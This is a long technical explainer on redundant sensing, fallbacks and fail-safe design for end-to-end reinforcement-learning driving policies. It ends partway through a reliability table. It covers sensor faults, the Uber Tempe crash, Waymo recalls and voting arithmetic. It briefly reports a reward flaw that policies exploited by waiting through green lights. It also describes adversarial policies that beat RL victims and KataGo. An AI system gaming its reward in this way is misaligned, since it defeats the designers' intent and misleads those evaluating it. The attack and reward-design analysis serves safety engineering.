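# Redundant Sensing and Fail-Safe Design for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Control Policies

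## Sensors, perception modules and end-to-end policies

Redundant sensing gives a machine more than one way to measure the same thing, so it can keep working when one of them fails. Fail-safe design means building the machine so that a failure leaves it in a harmless state, such as parked on the shoulder. Both ideas suit systems made of separate parts, where a spare can replace a broken one. Many newer driving systems and robots instead run on an end-to-end policy, a single learned function that turns raw sensor data into steering and braking, or into a short path for the vehicle to follow. Developers train some of these policies with reinforcement learning (RL), where the policy learns by trial and reward, usually in simulation, instead of by copying labelled answers. A fallback is harder to build into a single function than into a chain of parts.

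### What each sensor measures, and what blinds it

Driverless vehicles rely mostly on cameras, lidar and radar, though Tesla uses cameras alone. These three sensor types are called modalities; each works on a different physical principle and fails in different ways.

A camera records light and colour in fine detail, so it is the sensor that can tell a red traffic light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate that from geometry. Glare, darkness, sudden changes of light and raindrops degrade the image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), adds lens damage, dead pixels and errors in the processor that assembles the image.

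Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return, or in some units measures a shift in frequency, to produce a cloud of points with accurate 3D positions. Fog and rain scatter the pulses. Dark and mirror-like surfaces return them poorly, and the points are sparse, with gaps between the scanning layers, as *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against camera-based driving, notes in its background on sensors.

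Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and measures range, speed and angle. It works equally well in the dark, and weather has little effect on it. *AD²* calls radar independent of the weather, but "resilient" is safer because Possenti and colleagues cite studies in which water and dust on the sensor's surface degraded it. Radar's particular weaknesses are ghost targets from echoes that bounce off several surfaces, interference from other radars, and wood, which is almost transparent to it.

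ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error as a gap between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of the intended behaviour. A cracked camera lens is a fault, the distorted pixels are an error, and a missed pedestrian is a failure. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, when equipment works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera in fog. Adding a second identical camera helps when a lens cracks, but not in fog.

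### From a chain of modules to one function

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical pipeline for using this data. Sensing collects raw measurements. Perception finds and classifies objects and marks the drivable area. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning picks a safe and comfortable path, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A map and a positioning system usually support the whole pipeline.

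The data passed between stages has an agreed meaning. A perception module, typically a network trained on labelled examples, might output "car, 32 metres ahead, 14 metres per second", and the planner can use this whether it came from a camera or a radar. Engineers can also test the module by itself.

The modular pipeline has drawbacks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, the standard survey of the field, that developers tune each module for a different objective, such as accuracy for the detector and safety and comfort for the planner. Errors also accumulate from one module to the next. Where people write the planning rules by hand, the rules can never cover every unusual situation on the road.

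An end-to-end policy removes the fixed interfaces. Chen and colleagues define such a system as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data as input and produces a plan or low-level control actions. "Differentiable" means that training can trace a bad braking decision back through every layer of the network, down to the ones that process pixels, and adjust them all together. In symbols, the policy π is

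aₜ = π(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

where oₜ is everything the vehicle observes at time t (images, perhaps lidar and radar, its own speed, a navigation instruction) and aₜ is the action. The action may be a planned path instead of a pedal position. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, have their policy output a list of future positions and headings, which an ordinary controller then tracks. The idea is old. In 1988 a small network named ALVINN took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and put out a steering command.

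The term "end-to-end" is used loosely. It describes how developers train a network but does not specify whether the network produces readable intermediate outputs, as Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A pure end-to-end policy outputs only a path or commands. The network of Rowe and colleagues is divided into a perception part and a planning part, but the perception part passes on an array of numbers whose meaning was set during training, so any other planner would need its own training to use it. A hybrid, such as Waymo's, also learns as one network but outputs objects and lanes that engineers can compare with the real scene. Some recent models fall in between. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super outputs written reasoning and answers to questions about the scene along with its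 path. This text should help an engineer investigate a mistake, but a second planner would have difficulty using it to drive.

Industry has moved quickly towards these designs. In 2024, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network in version 12 of its driving software, a release that Nebot and Berrio Perez treat as the turning point. In Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026), Urtasun, who runs the self-driving truck company Waabi, says that black-box networks from sensors to action have become mainstream in cars that a human still supervises. Her statement is decent evidence because she sells a rival design and was criticising the trend. The Korea Times' *Kakao Mobility honing self-driving tech to bring robotaxi to everyday use* (2026) reports that the Korean ride-hailing company planned to use one model for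 both perception and decisions by the end of 2026, while keeping rule-based safety checks on its decisions.

### Labels, human driving and reward

A perception module learns from labels. A person or other software marks the cars in an image, and training adjusts the network until its output matches the labels. Nobody can label the one correct steering angle for a scene in the same way, so a policy needs a different training signal.

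Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of human drivers. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, penalises the difference between the network's action and the human's at the same moment. This is stable and scales well with data. However, careful drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. A small error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the network's next action is a little worse, and the errors compound. Cloned policies can also learn spurious correlations between the image and the driver's actions.

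RL lets the policy make its own mistakes. The policy drives in a simulator, receives a number at every step, and training adjusts it to raise the total, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. A compact example comes from Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*:

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each p is a soft penalty for something like speeding; it equals 1 while the car obeys the rule and drops below 1 otherwise. T is a terminal penalty, equal to 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 for everything else, and any major infraction ends the drive. A step that covers 0.2% of the route earns 0.2 points, or 0.1 if the car is speeding and the speeding factor is one half. A crash subtracts 1 point and forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. Because the rewards for a route total at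 most 100 points, no loophole can yield unlimited reward.

That last property addresses a failure seen with an older reward, from a planner named Roach. It rewarded the car for holding the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator stay red for long and green only briefly, so some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. The simple reward gives the policy fewer hints, and with a small training batch of 256 samples, policies trained with it had a driving score of 21 out of 100, against 34 with the older reward. With 1,024 samples, the simple reward reached 38 while the older one fell to 2. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) ran eight sanity checks on published driving rewards and found near-universal flaws.

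The CaRL reward formula has no term for sensors. If no sensor fails in training, a policy that relies entirely on one camera can earn as much reward as one that spreads its reliance across camera, lidar and radar. This issue does not arise in CaRL, because its policy receives a perfect overhead map from the simulator.

### Acting on part of the picture

A real vehicle cannot observe the full state of a street, which includes the exact position and speed of everyone on it, even a child behind a parked van. Its policy has only the current sensor data and whatever it retains from earlier. Theorists call this partial observability and usually model it as a partially observable Markov decision process. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formulates the driving problem this way. Two different states can produce the same images, and the right action may differ between them.

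Memory recovers some of the information missing from the current images, such as the presence of a cyclist who has passed behind a bus, or an object's speed, which a single still image does not measure directly. Published policies vary in how much history they use. The camera planner in *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues at Xiaomi, 2026) receives only the current images, the car's own motion and a navigation command.

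A driving policy can learn caution under partial observability from reward alone. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi et al., 2026) trained a policy on simulated camera views that hide occluded objects and shrink distant ones to a few pixels. The policy learned to slow down near obstructions and where its line of sight ended, then to speed up once the road was clear. Policies trained on the simulator's full state do not need to learn this, because they can react to cars that no camera could show. A camera policy trained to imitate such a policy learns decisions that depend on information missing from its own view.

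Degraded sensing makes the problem of hidden objects worse. A smear on the lens hides objects much as a parked van does, but it can leave a washed-out patch that looks like open road, whereas the van appears in the image and shows where the view is blocked.

### How far RL on raw sensor data has come

Chen and colleagues wrote in their survey that no end-to-end RL result could compete with imitation. They suspected that reward gave too weak a learning signal to train a deep vision network. One early attempt needed about 50 million steps and 57 days of training, and still lagged. They also mention a policy that learned by RL to follow a lane in a real car on an empty street.

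*Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) got past this obstacle by training two world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will unfold. The first was trained on privileged data, the simulator's exact overhead map, and a planner learned to drive inside it. The second was then trained on camera video, with its internal states forced to match those of the first. The camera policy practised with the two models side by side, taking its rewards from the privileged one. After training, the policy drives from the sensors only. Taking rewards from the privileged model mattered because neighbouring video frames look nearly identical but can carry very different rewards. When the camera model had to predict rewards itself, success on a ten-route test fell from 7.5 routes to 3.4.

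On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes with one dangerous situation each, Raw2Drive completed 50.2%, against 35.0% for the best imitation method in its comparison. A planner with privileged data completed 85.4%, so driving from pixels was still much less successful. Raw2Drive's lead over imitation also depended on which methods it was compared with. Shi and colleagues list SimLingo, which learned purely by imitation, at 67.3% on the same benchmark. Their own system, CLEAR, reached 69.5% by freezing an imitation-trained model and using RL only to learn corrections to its path and speed. The gain over SimLingo is small, but on a benchmark of longer routes the corrections raised the success rate from zero to 25%.

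*ZTRS* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains a driving policy without any imitation, using recorded drives with real images. The policy chooses among 16,384 fixed four-second trajectories. A rule-based formula scores every trajectory for safety, legality and progress, and training uses all the scores at once to shift probability towards the better ones, instead of sampling a few trajectories at random. The policy performed about as well as imitation. It scored 45.5 on the harder benchmark, Navhard, against 45.3 for the strongest rival in the paper's table, and 86.2 against 87.1 on the easier one, Navtest. Because the data are recordings, the policy's actions during training don't affect what it observes next.

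Work in 2026 has mostly increased scale, and it differs in where it applies RL. Rowe and colleagues judge that RL directly from pixels needs too much data at full model size, so they train a small teacher on exact simulator data and then train the camera network to copy it. DriveZero takes the same approach, with a teacher that trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. Its best camera student scored 95.3 on a planning benchmark where the recorded human driver scores 94.8. However, Xiaomi's trial on real roads used the teacher, which received its input from separate detection and mapping modules, so the RL policy in that trial was part of a modular system. Yin and colleagues ran RL directly on images for 50 billion steps, or roughly 35 million kilometres. Their images consist of flat-coloured boxes and lines, and they leave transfer to real camera images for future work. *RAD*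 (2025) trained in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, used imitation alongside RL to keep the driving similar to a human's, and reported a collision rate three times lower than that of imitation-based methods.

That mixture is also the commercial norm, as far as outsiders can tell. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common approach in which imitation builds a competent baseline and RL then works on rare and dangerous cases. NVIDIA offers developers tools for the same sequence. In research, *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) calls imitation the usual foundation, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds RL most useful as a complement to it. For redundancy, the exact proportions of imitation and RL probably matter less than the fact that the result is a single function that takes input from every sensor.

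### Terms for failure and fallback

Sensors are redundant for a job if each can do it alone, and complementary if each does a part that the others cannot. Lidar and radar, for example, are redundant for measuring the distance to the car ahead, but neither can replace the camera for detecting the colour of a traffic light. Redundancy also depends on conditions, because dense fog can disable camera and lidar together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several channels at once. A channel is a complete path from sensing to an output that works without the other paths, so three sensors that feed one network make up a single channel.

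A fail-safe system goes to a safe state after a fault, while a fail-operational system keeps doing its job, at least for a while. Fail-safe design is easy for a machine that can just switch off. A driverless car at motorway speed has to keep sensing and steering until it reaches a stable, stopped state, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition, so it needs some fail-operational ability even to stop safely.

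All of this is relative to the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer designed it to drive. Kakao Mobility's pilot service, for instance, runs in Seoul's Gangnam area between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. If a domain excludes heavy fog or snow, a change in the weather can put the vehicle outside it mid-trip, even if every sensor is working.

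## Why a perception module can fall back and a whole policy often cannot

Suppose a car is driving west at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, into a low evening sun. A van has stopped in its lane 40 metres ahead, and glare washes out the van in the camera image. Whether the car brakes in time depends on its other sensors and on whether its software has a point where their data can replace the camera's.

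### Swapping one obstacle list for another

In a modular car, the glare makes the camera's perception module report an empty road when a stationary vehicle is 40 metres ahead. A second module that uses only lidar still reports an obstacle at 40 metres, because a lidar supplies its own light. The planner needs a list of obstacles with positions and speeds, so it can use the lidar module's entry unchanged. Braking firmly from 14 metres per second, at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres. If the software takes a full second to discard the camera's report, the car travels another 14 metres and still stops 12 metres short of the vehicle.

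This works because both modules describe the same physical fact in the same format. If one reports a clear road and the other an obstacle, at least one of them is wrong. Software can detect the conflict, brake as a precaution and determine afterwards which sensor is unreliable. The planner does not need retraining, although one tuned to the typical errors of a camera module may cope less well with those of a lidar module.

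The fallback is only partial because lidar cannot read the traffic light behind the van. But engineers can list such gaps in advance and decide what the car should do about each.

### The same glare with a single policy

Suppose the car instead uses a pure end-to-end policy that takes in camera and lidar data together and outputs a path. The lidar still returns clean points from the van, but whether the car brakes depends on how much weight the policy learned to give those points. If the camera worked throughout training, the policy has never encountered a white image combined with good lidar data. Developers can prepare for this with sensor dropout, which blanks inputs at random during training. But they can't repair the problem at the moment of failure, because the network has no obstacle list into which other software could write "van, 40 metres".

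An end-to-end policy's only output with an agreed meaning is the action, so a substitute has to supply actions. A second policy, trained on lidar alone, could run in the background, but comparing its plans with the first policy's is much harder than comparing two obstacle lists. One policy might steer left around a van while the other brakes behind it. After three seconds the two plans differ by a lane's width and most of the car's speed, yet both are good driving. Averaging them would send the car half a lane to the left at reduced speed, into the corner of the van. If both policies plan to continue at 50 km/h, their agreement is worthless. Unlike a disagreement between obstacle lists, a disagreement between plans does not necessarily mean there is an error, which is also why voting among such outputs needs special methods.

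The effects of a wrong action also last after its cause is gone. If the sun goes behind a building after two seconds of glare, the camera module's next report is as good as any other, because its earlier mistakes did not change the scene. A policy that steered badly for those two seconds has moved the car, so its next images come from the wrong place on the road. *AD²* describes how such closed-loop driving, in which each output affects later inputs, can turn an attack on the camera into a cascade of errors. A modular car also drives in a closed loop, but its engineers can test the perception module by itself on recorded images, one frame at a time. Testing a policy on recorded images does not show where its errors would have taken the car.

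The substitute also has to start from wherever the first policy left the car. If the first policy had begun to pull out around the van when the glare struck, the car is now across the centre line with traffic approaching. The lidar policy would have braked behind the van, so it rarely got into this position in training and had little practice at getting out of it. Policies trained by behaviour cloning have the same weakness. The lidar policy may also lack information that the first policy held in memory, such as the presence of a cyclist the camera detected before the glare.

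Finally, a substitute policy must do the whole job. A lidar module can be useful without detecting traffic lights because other modules handle those, but a lidar policy that takes over the car has to cross the next junction without being able to tell red from green. Developers can make the second policy as capable as the first by giving it its own full set of sensors, but most practical designs give it a smaller job, such as stopping safely.

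### A policy that failed on accurate data

The glare example starts with a bad measurement, but a learned policy can also fail when every measurement is correct. In the classic demonstration, *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried to defeat policies trained by RL without tampering with their inputs. Earlier attacks had altered the pixels that a policy received, which other people in traffic cannot do. They can only move around, and the sensors report those movements correctly.

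The experiment used two-player games between simulated robots. In one, called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each robot receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints. These values come straight from the simulator, so they contain no sensor error. The paper calls the policies under attack "victims". Another team had trained them by self-play, against older versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps.

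Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and used RL to train a new opponent against it, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. The opponent could sample the victim's actions but had no access to the network's internals. Its training took about eight hours on four processor cores and ran for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim.

The adversarial blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually fell over without the two touching. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It had found particular postures that made the runner's network produce bad actions. Strange behavior alone does not explain the result, because an opponent that moved randomly and one that stayed still each won less than 1% of games against the same runner.

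To confirm this, the team blinded the victim by replacing the opponent's joint positions in its input with fixed values from a typical starting pose, leaving everything else unchanged. Blinding the victim raised a normal blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary, the blinded victim won 99% of games. This showed that accurate data about the opponent had been causing the falls.

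Redundant sensing would not have helped the runner. A second sensor measuring the opponent's joints would have returned the same correct positions, and the network would have responded the same way. A backup policy that ignored those positions would have beaten the adversary, but only if something had triggered the switch to it. The backup would also have played worse in ordinary games.

The 86% comes from games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so it is not a forecast for traffic. Gleave and colleagues deliberately left out driving, where road users mostly cooperate and someone bent on a collision can exploit even an ideal driver. They also found that adversaries did much worse in a wrestling game between four-legged robots, where the opponent's position consists of 15 numbers, than in the humanoid version, where it consists of 24. They took this as evidence that policies with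 larger inputs are easier to attack. If this holds for camera images with millions of pixels, end-to-end driving policies may be especially vulnerable, but a comparison of two robot bodies is weak evidence that it does.

### What later work found

Gleave and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training the victim against its attacker, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. The victim trained only against the adversary forgot how to play a normal opponent, so they also trained one against a mixture of the two, which lost only a little of its ordinary skill. But when they repeated the attack on the retrained victims, new adversaries won at least as often as before, by lying down and tripping the runner. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), a plain-language account of the work, treats this change of tactics as a sign that the retrained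 policies were more robust.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that strong policies can also be exploited. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Go has no hidden information and no sensors to fail. Using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, they trained an adversary that won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to let a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured. Searching more positions helped KataGo only somewhat, as the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

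The team's first adversary had tricked KataGo into passing too early, so they added a hand-written rule that forbade such passes. The rule worked, but training against the protected program then produced the ring attack, which has nothing to do with passing. The ring attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, so those programs would have made poor backups for KataGo. Two driving policies trained by similar methods on similar data might also share weaknesses, and a second policy would then add less protection than its cost suggests.

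KataGo's developer later added positions from the attacks to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. That is well below the original success rate, so the training helped but did not remove the weakness. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that, in games with more than two sides, simple retraining gave victims little protection against its attack.

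This remedy is also harder to apply to driving because driving is largely cooperative. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains why adversarial training breaks down in cooperative games. An adversary rewarded only when its partner fails will sabotage the game, even if that harms the adversary too, and no partner policy could do well. In traffic, such an adversary could swerve into the other car every time, which would teach the other car's policy very little. Researchers therefore have to restrict the adversary to behaviour that makes sense for a road user with its own interests.

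The lesson has held up better for testing. Gleave's victim policies did well on average against normal and random opponents, and a human tester would hardly have considered an opponent lying on the floor a serious challenge. He recommends attacking a safety-critical policy with trained adversaries before relying on it. A successful attack shows that the policy can do at least that badly, but a failed one proves much less, as the repeated rounds against KataGo illustrate.

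### Tempe: many sensors and one decision

A modular car that can swap one sensor's output for another's can still crash when all its sensors work. On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The fullest record is the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

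The car, a modified Volvo, had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its driving system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph, or about 20 metres per second. At the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 28 metres. Redundancy had worked up to this point, because radar and lidar detected her in the dark well before she became visible in the forward camera's video, only about 2 seconds before impact.

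The errors began when the software combined data from different sensors. Radar classified the woman crossing the road as a vehicle and estimated her speed. Less than half a second later, lidar detected an unknown object, which the software treated as new, with no history or speed. Over the next few seconds the label changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle". After each change, the software ignored the object's past positions when predicting its path, so it predicted either that she was standing still or that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

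The software finally placed her in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Stopping in the remaining 22 metres or so would have required braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared, more than the software was allowed to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

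Every sensor on the car fed the same prediction and braking logic, so for redundancy purposes the driving system was a single channel. The Volvo came with a second channel, a factory-installed emergency braking system with its own radar and camera. Uber's system disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but an independent brake would very likely have made the crash less severe.

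The modular design did help after the crash, because investigators could trace the object's label and predicted path over time and identify the rule that discarded its history. Uber changed that rule, added mid-block crossing as a possible pedestrian goal, removed the one-second pause and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the revised software identified the woman 88 metres away and braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact. A pure end-to-end policy would have left investigators with sensor recordings and a series of planned paths, and retraining would probably have been the main remedy.

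### Waymo's recalls in 2026

The 2026 Waymo recalls describe wrong behaviour in robotaxis with some of the richest sensing on the road, including cameras, lidar and radar. They don't test either pure design, because Waymo's driving system is a hybrid, and they don't measure how often the wrong behaviour happens. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed*, and the company claims far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

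The flood recall is the clearest example of a decision failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo states in its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. A better estimate of the water's depth might have changed that action, but the car already had enough information to justify stopping. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it used maps and weather restrictions to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood, which narrowed their operational design domain without changing how they respond to water.

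Waymo has had more persistent trouble with closed freeway lanes, involving more than one kind of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. These were detection failures in the sense that the software did not recognise what the signs meant, even if the cameras recorded them clearly. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the system had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, which leaves open whether detection or decision was at fault. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger on one trip in May said the car sped up with construction signs and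 flashing lights in view.

By the end of June, Waymo had installed software meant to improve both recognition and priorities. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. It also describes a car that briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred the cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and a new recall covered all 4,488 vehicles. Nobody was hurt in the eleven incidents. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November, and public accounts do not show whether the cars missed the closures or recognised them and went ahead anyway. A mixture of the two might help explain why the first repair did not last.

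The second November recall concerns police hand signals, and a memory failure is the most likely cause. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a car enthusiasts' site that tends to dramatise, but the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also says the car was following an officer's directions before something blocked its view. The car had recognised the signal, since it obeyed, but it stopped following the order once the officer was out of sight. An outsider cannot rule out a decision error, in which the system retained the order but gave more weight to the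 empty junction. More sensors on the same roof would not have helped much in either case, because the traffic would have blocked their view too.

An earlier recall involved a similar mistake without the blocked view. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo says in the filing that it designed the system to avoid holding up buses, so this looks more like a conflict between two goals, and therefore a decision-making failure. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked, since most of the violations it was investigating came after the update.

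### What is structural and what depends on design

Tempe and the flood recall suggest that the contrast depends on where the fault occurs. A modular car can fall back when something goes wrong before the obstacle list, because another sensor can fill in the list. When the planner makes a bad decision from a good list, the modular car has the same problem as the end-to-end car. Its planner also outputs a path, several paths may be acceptable, and any replacement has to drive from wherever the car is. A pure end-to-end policy extends this difficulty to the whole system, so a blinded camera, which a modular car could have handled at the perception stage, becomes a problem of choosing actions.

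Some of this difficulty comes from the task itself, so no architecture can remove it. Any fallback for a driving policy must also choose actions. There will always be more than one good response to a stopped van, and a moving car's last decision will always affect the situation it faces next. Extra sensors cannot correct a wrong response to accurate data, whichever kind of software produces it.

Leaving out the obstacle list, by contrast, is a design choice, since hybrid systems include one. How much the list helps depends on how the network uses it. If the list is only a side output, software can compare it with the lidar data and detect that the camera missed a van, but correcting the list will not change the path. If the planner takes the list as input, a correction can change the braking. Even then, many planners also receive learned features that still carry the effects of the glare.

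Developers also choose how well to train the policy to cope with a missing sensor, and how much a backup has to do. A backup that only needs to brake to a stop in its lane does not have to read traffic lights or navigate a city. But it takes over at the car's current position and speed, so even this smaller job can be difficult while the car is overtaking.

Ordinary software around the network can also help. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of driving agents in the CARLA simulator, includes a case in which a doctored image led the learned model to predict a left turn. The agent's rules, which used GPS, counteracted the error. This worked because the position data did not come through the camera, and because simple software can check whether the route turns left at a given point. The same rules would not help with the van in the glare,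 since GPS data contain no information about stopped vehicles.

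## Choosing sensors and calculating what redundancy gains

Lidar can detect a van that glare hides from the camera, but in dense fog both sensors might miss it. The value of a spare sensor depends on which faults it shares with the sensor it backs up, so designers start by listing what can go wrong.

### What can fail, and what fails with it

| Fault | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of one unit | One view gone | One sector of 3D points gone | One sector of range and speed gone |
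| Mud, water or dust on the sensor | Serious | Serious | Moderate |
| Darkness | Serious | None | None |
| Low sun | Serious | Slight | None |
| Fog, heavy rain, snow | Serious | Moderate to serious | Slight |
| Sensor out of alignment | Objects in the wrong place | Objects in the wrong place | Objects in the wrong place |
| Timing error | Moving objects in the wrong place | Moving objects in the wrong place | Moving objects in the wrong place |
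| Shared power, network or computing | Gone with the others | Gone with the others | Gone with the others |

Complete sensor failure is the easiest fault to handle because software detects the missing data at once and an identical spare can take over. Partial faults are harder because the sensor keeps sending data. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) gives the examples of mud on the front camera's lens and a large metal plate in the road, which can make radar readings unreliable even though the radar is working as designed.

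In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) assume that in fog a camera keeps 45% of its clear-day performance, a lidar 60% and a radar 90%. In rain the figures are 60%, 75% and 95%, and at night only the camera's performance drops. They chose these values for a demonstration rather than measuring them, but the ranking agrees with the physics.

A sensor that has turned slightly on its mount still sends clean data, but the data puts every object in the wrong position. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, gives the example of a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car has to start braking immediately at 3 metres per second squared if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the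 vehicle is on the roadside. The two positions are only 5 metres apart, about 3% of the distance to the vehicle, so a camera that has turned by just under two degrees can make the car confuse them.

Timing errors cause a similar problem with moving objects. If camera images arrive a tenth of a second late and the software pairs them with fresh lidar points, an oncoming car closing at 28 metres per second appears in two places 2.8 metres apart.

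Combining sensors that work on different physical principles does not protect against the failure in the last row of the table, because one blown fuse or overheated processor can disable a camera, a lidar and a radar together. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD robotaxi, which uses Mobileye's driving system, therefore splits its main processors between two units. If one burns out, the van can still reach the side of the road, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*.

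### What voting gains

The benefit of redundancy is simplest to calculate when three complete channels each produce a yes-or-no output for the same question, such as whether there is an obstacle in the lane ahead, and the system accepts the output that at least two of them share. The question has to be about the scene rather than the driving plan, because two good plans can differ.

Let e be the probability that a channel answers wrongly on a given occasion, and assume that the channels fail independently. The vote goes wrong if exactly two channels fail, which can happen in three ways with probability e²(1 − e) each, or if all three fail, with probability e³. The total is

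3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

When e = 0.001, a single channel is wrong 1,000 times in a million, and the vote is wrong about 3 times in a million.

Now suppose 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that make all three channels fail at once. Reliability engineers call this share β. Shared failures contribute βe, or 50 failures in a million, which voting cannot prevent. The other 95% remain independent, at 0.00095 per channel, and add 3 × 0.00095², or about 2.7 in a million. The total rises to about 53 in a million, 95% of it from shared causes.

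Voting still beats a single channel by a factor of 19. But a fourth or fifth channel would barely reduce the total, because the 50 shared failures remain however many channels there are. Halving β to 2.5% would cut the total to about 28. Once a car has three channels, engineers therefore gain more by separating them than by adding another. The voter is also a shared part, so its failures add directly to the total.

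A shared cause can make the vote less reliable just by raising every channel's failure rate at the same time. If each channel never fails in clear weather but fails 10% of the time in fog, and fog makes up 1% of driving, the average e is still 0.001. Even if the channels err independently within the fog, the vote fails there 2.8% of the time. Over all driving that is 280 failures in a million, more than ninety times the figure calculated from the average. Engineers who put a failure rate measured over mixed weather into the formula will underestimate how often the vote fails in this way.

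A channel can miss an obstacle or report one that is not there, and a rule that reduces one error may increase the other. The probability of a false alarm is f. If the channels are independent and the probabilities are small, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Chance of missing a real obstacle | Chance of braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | e | f |
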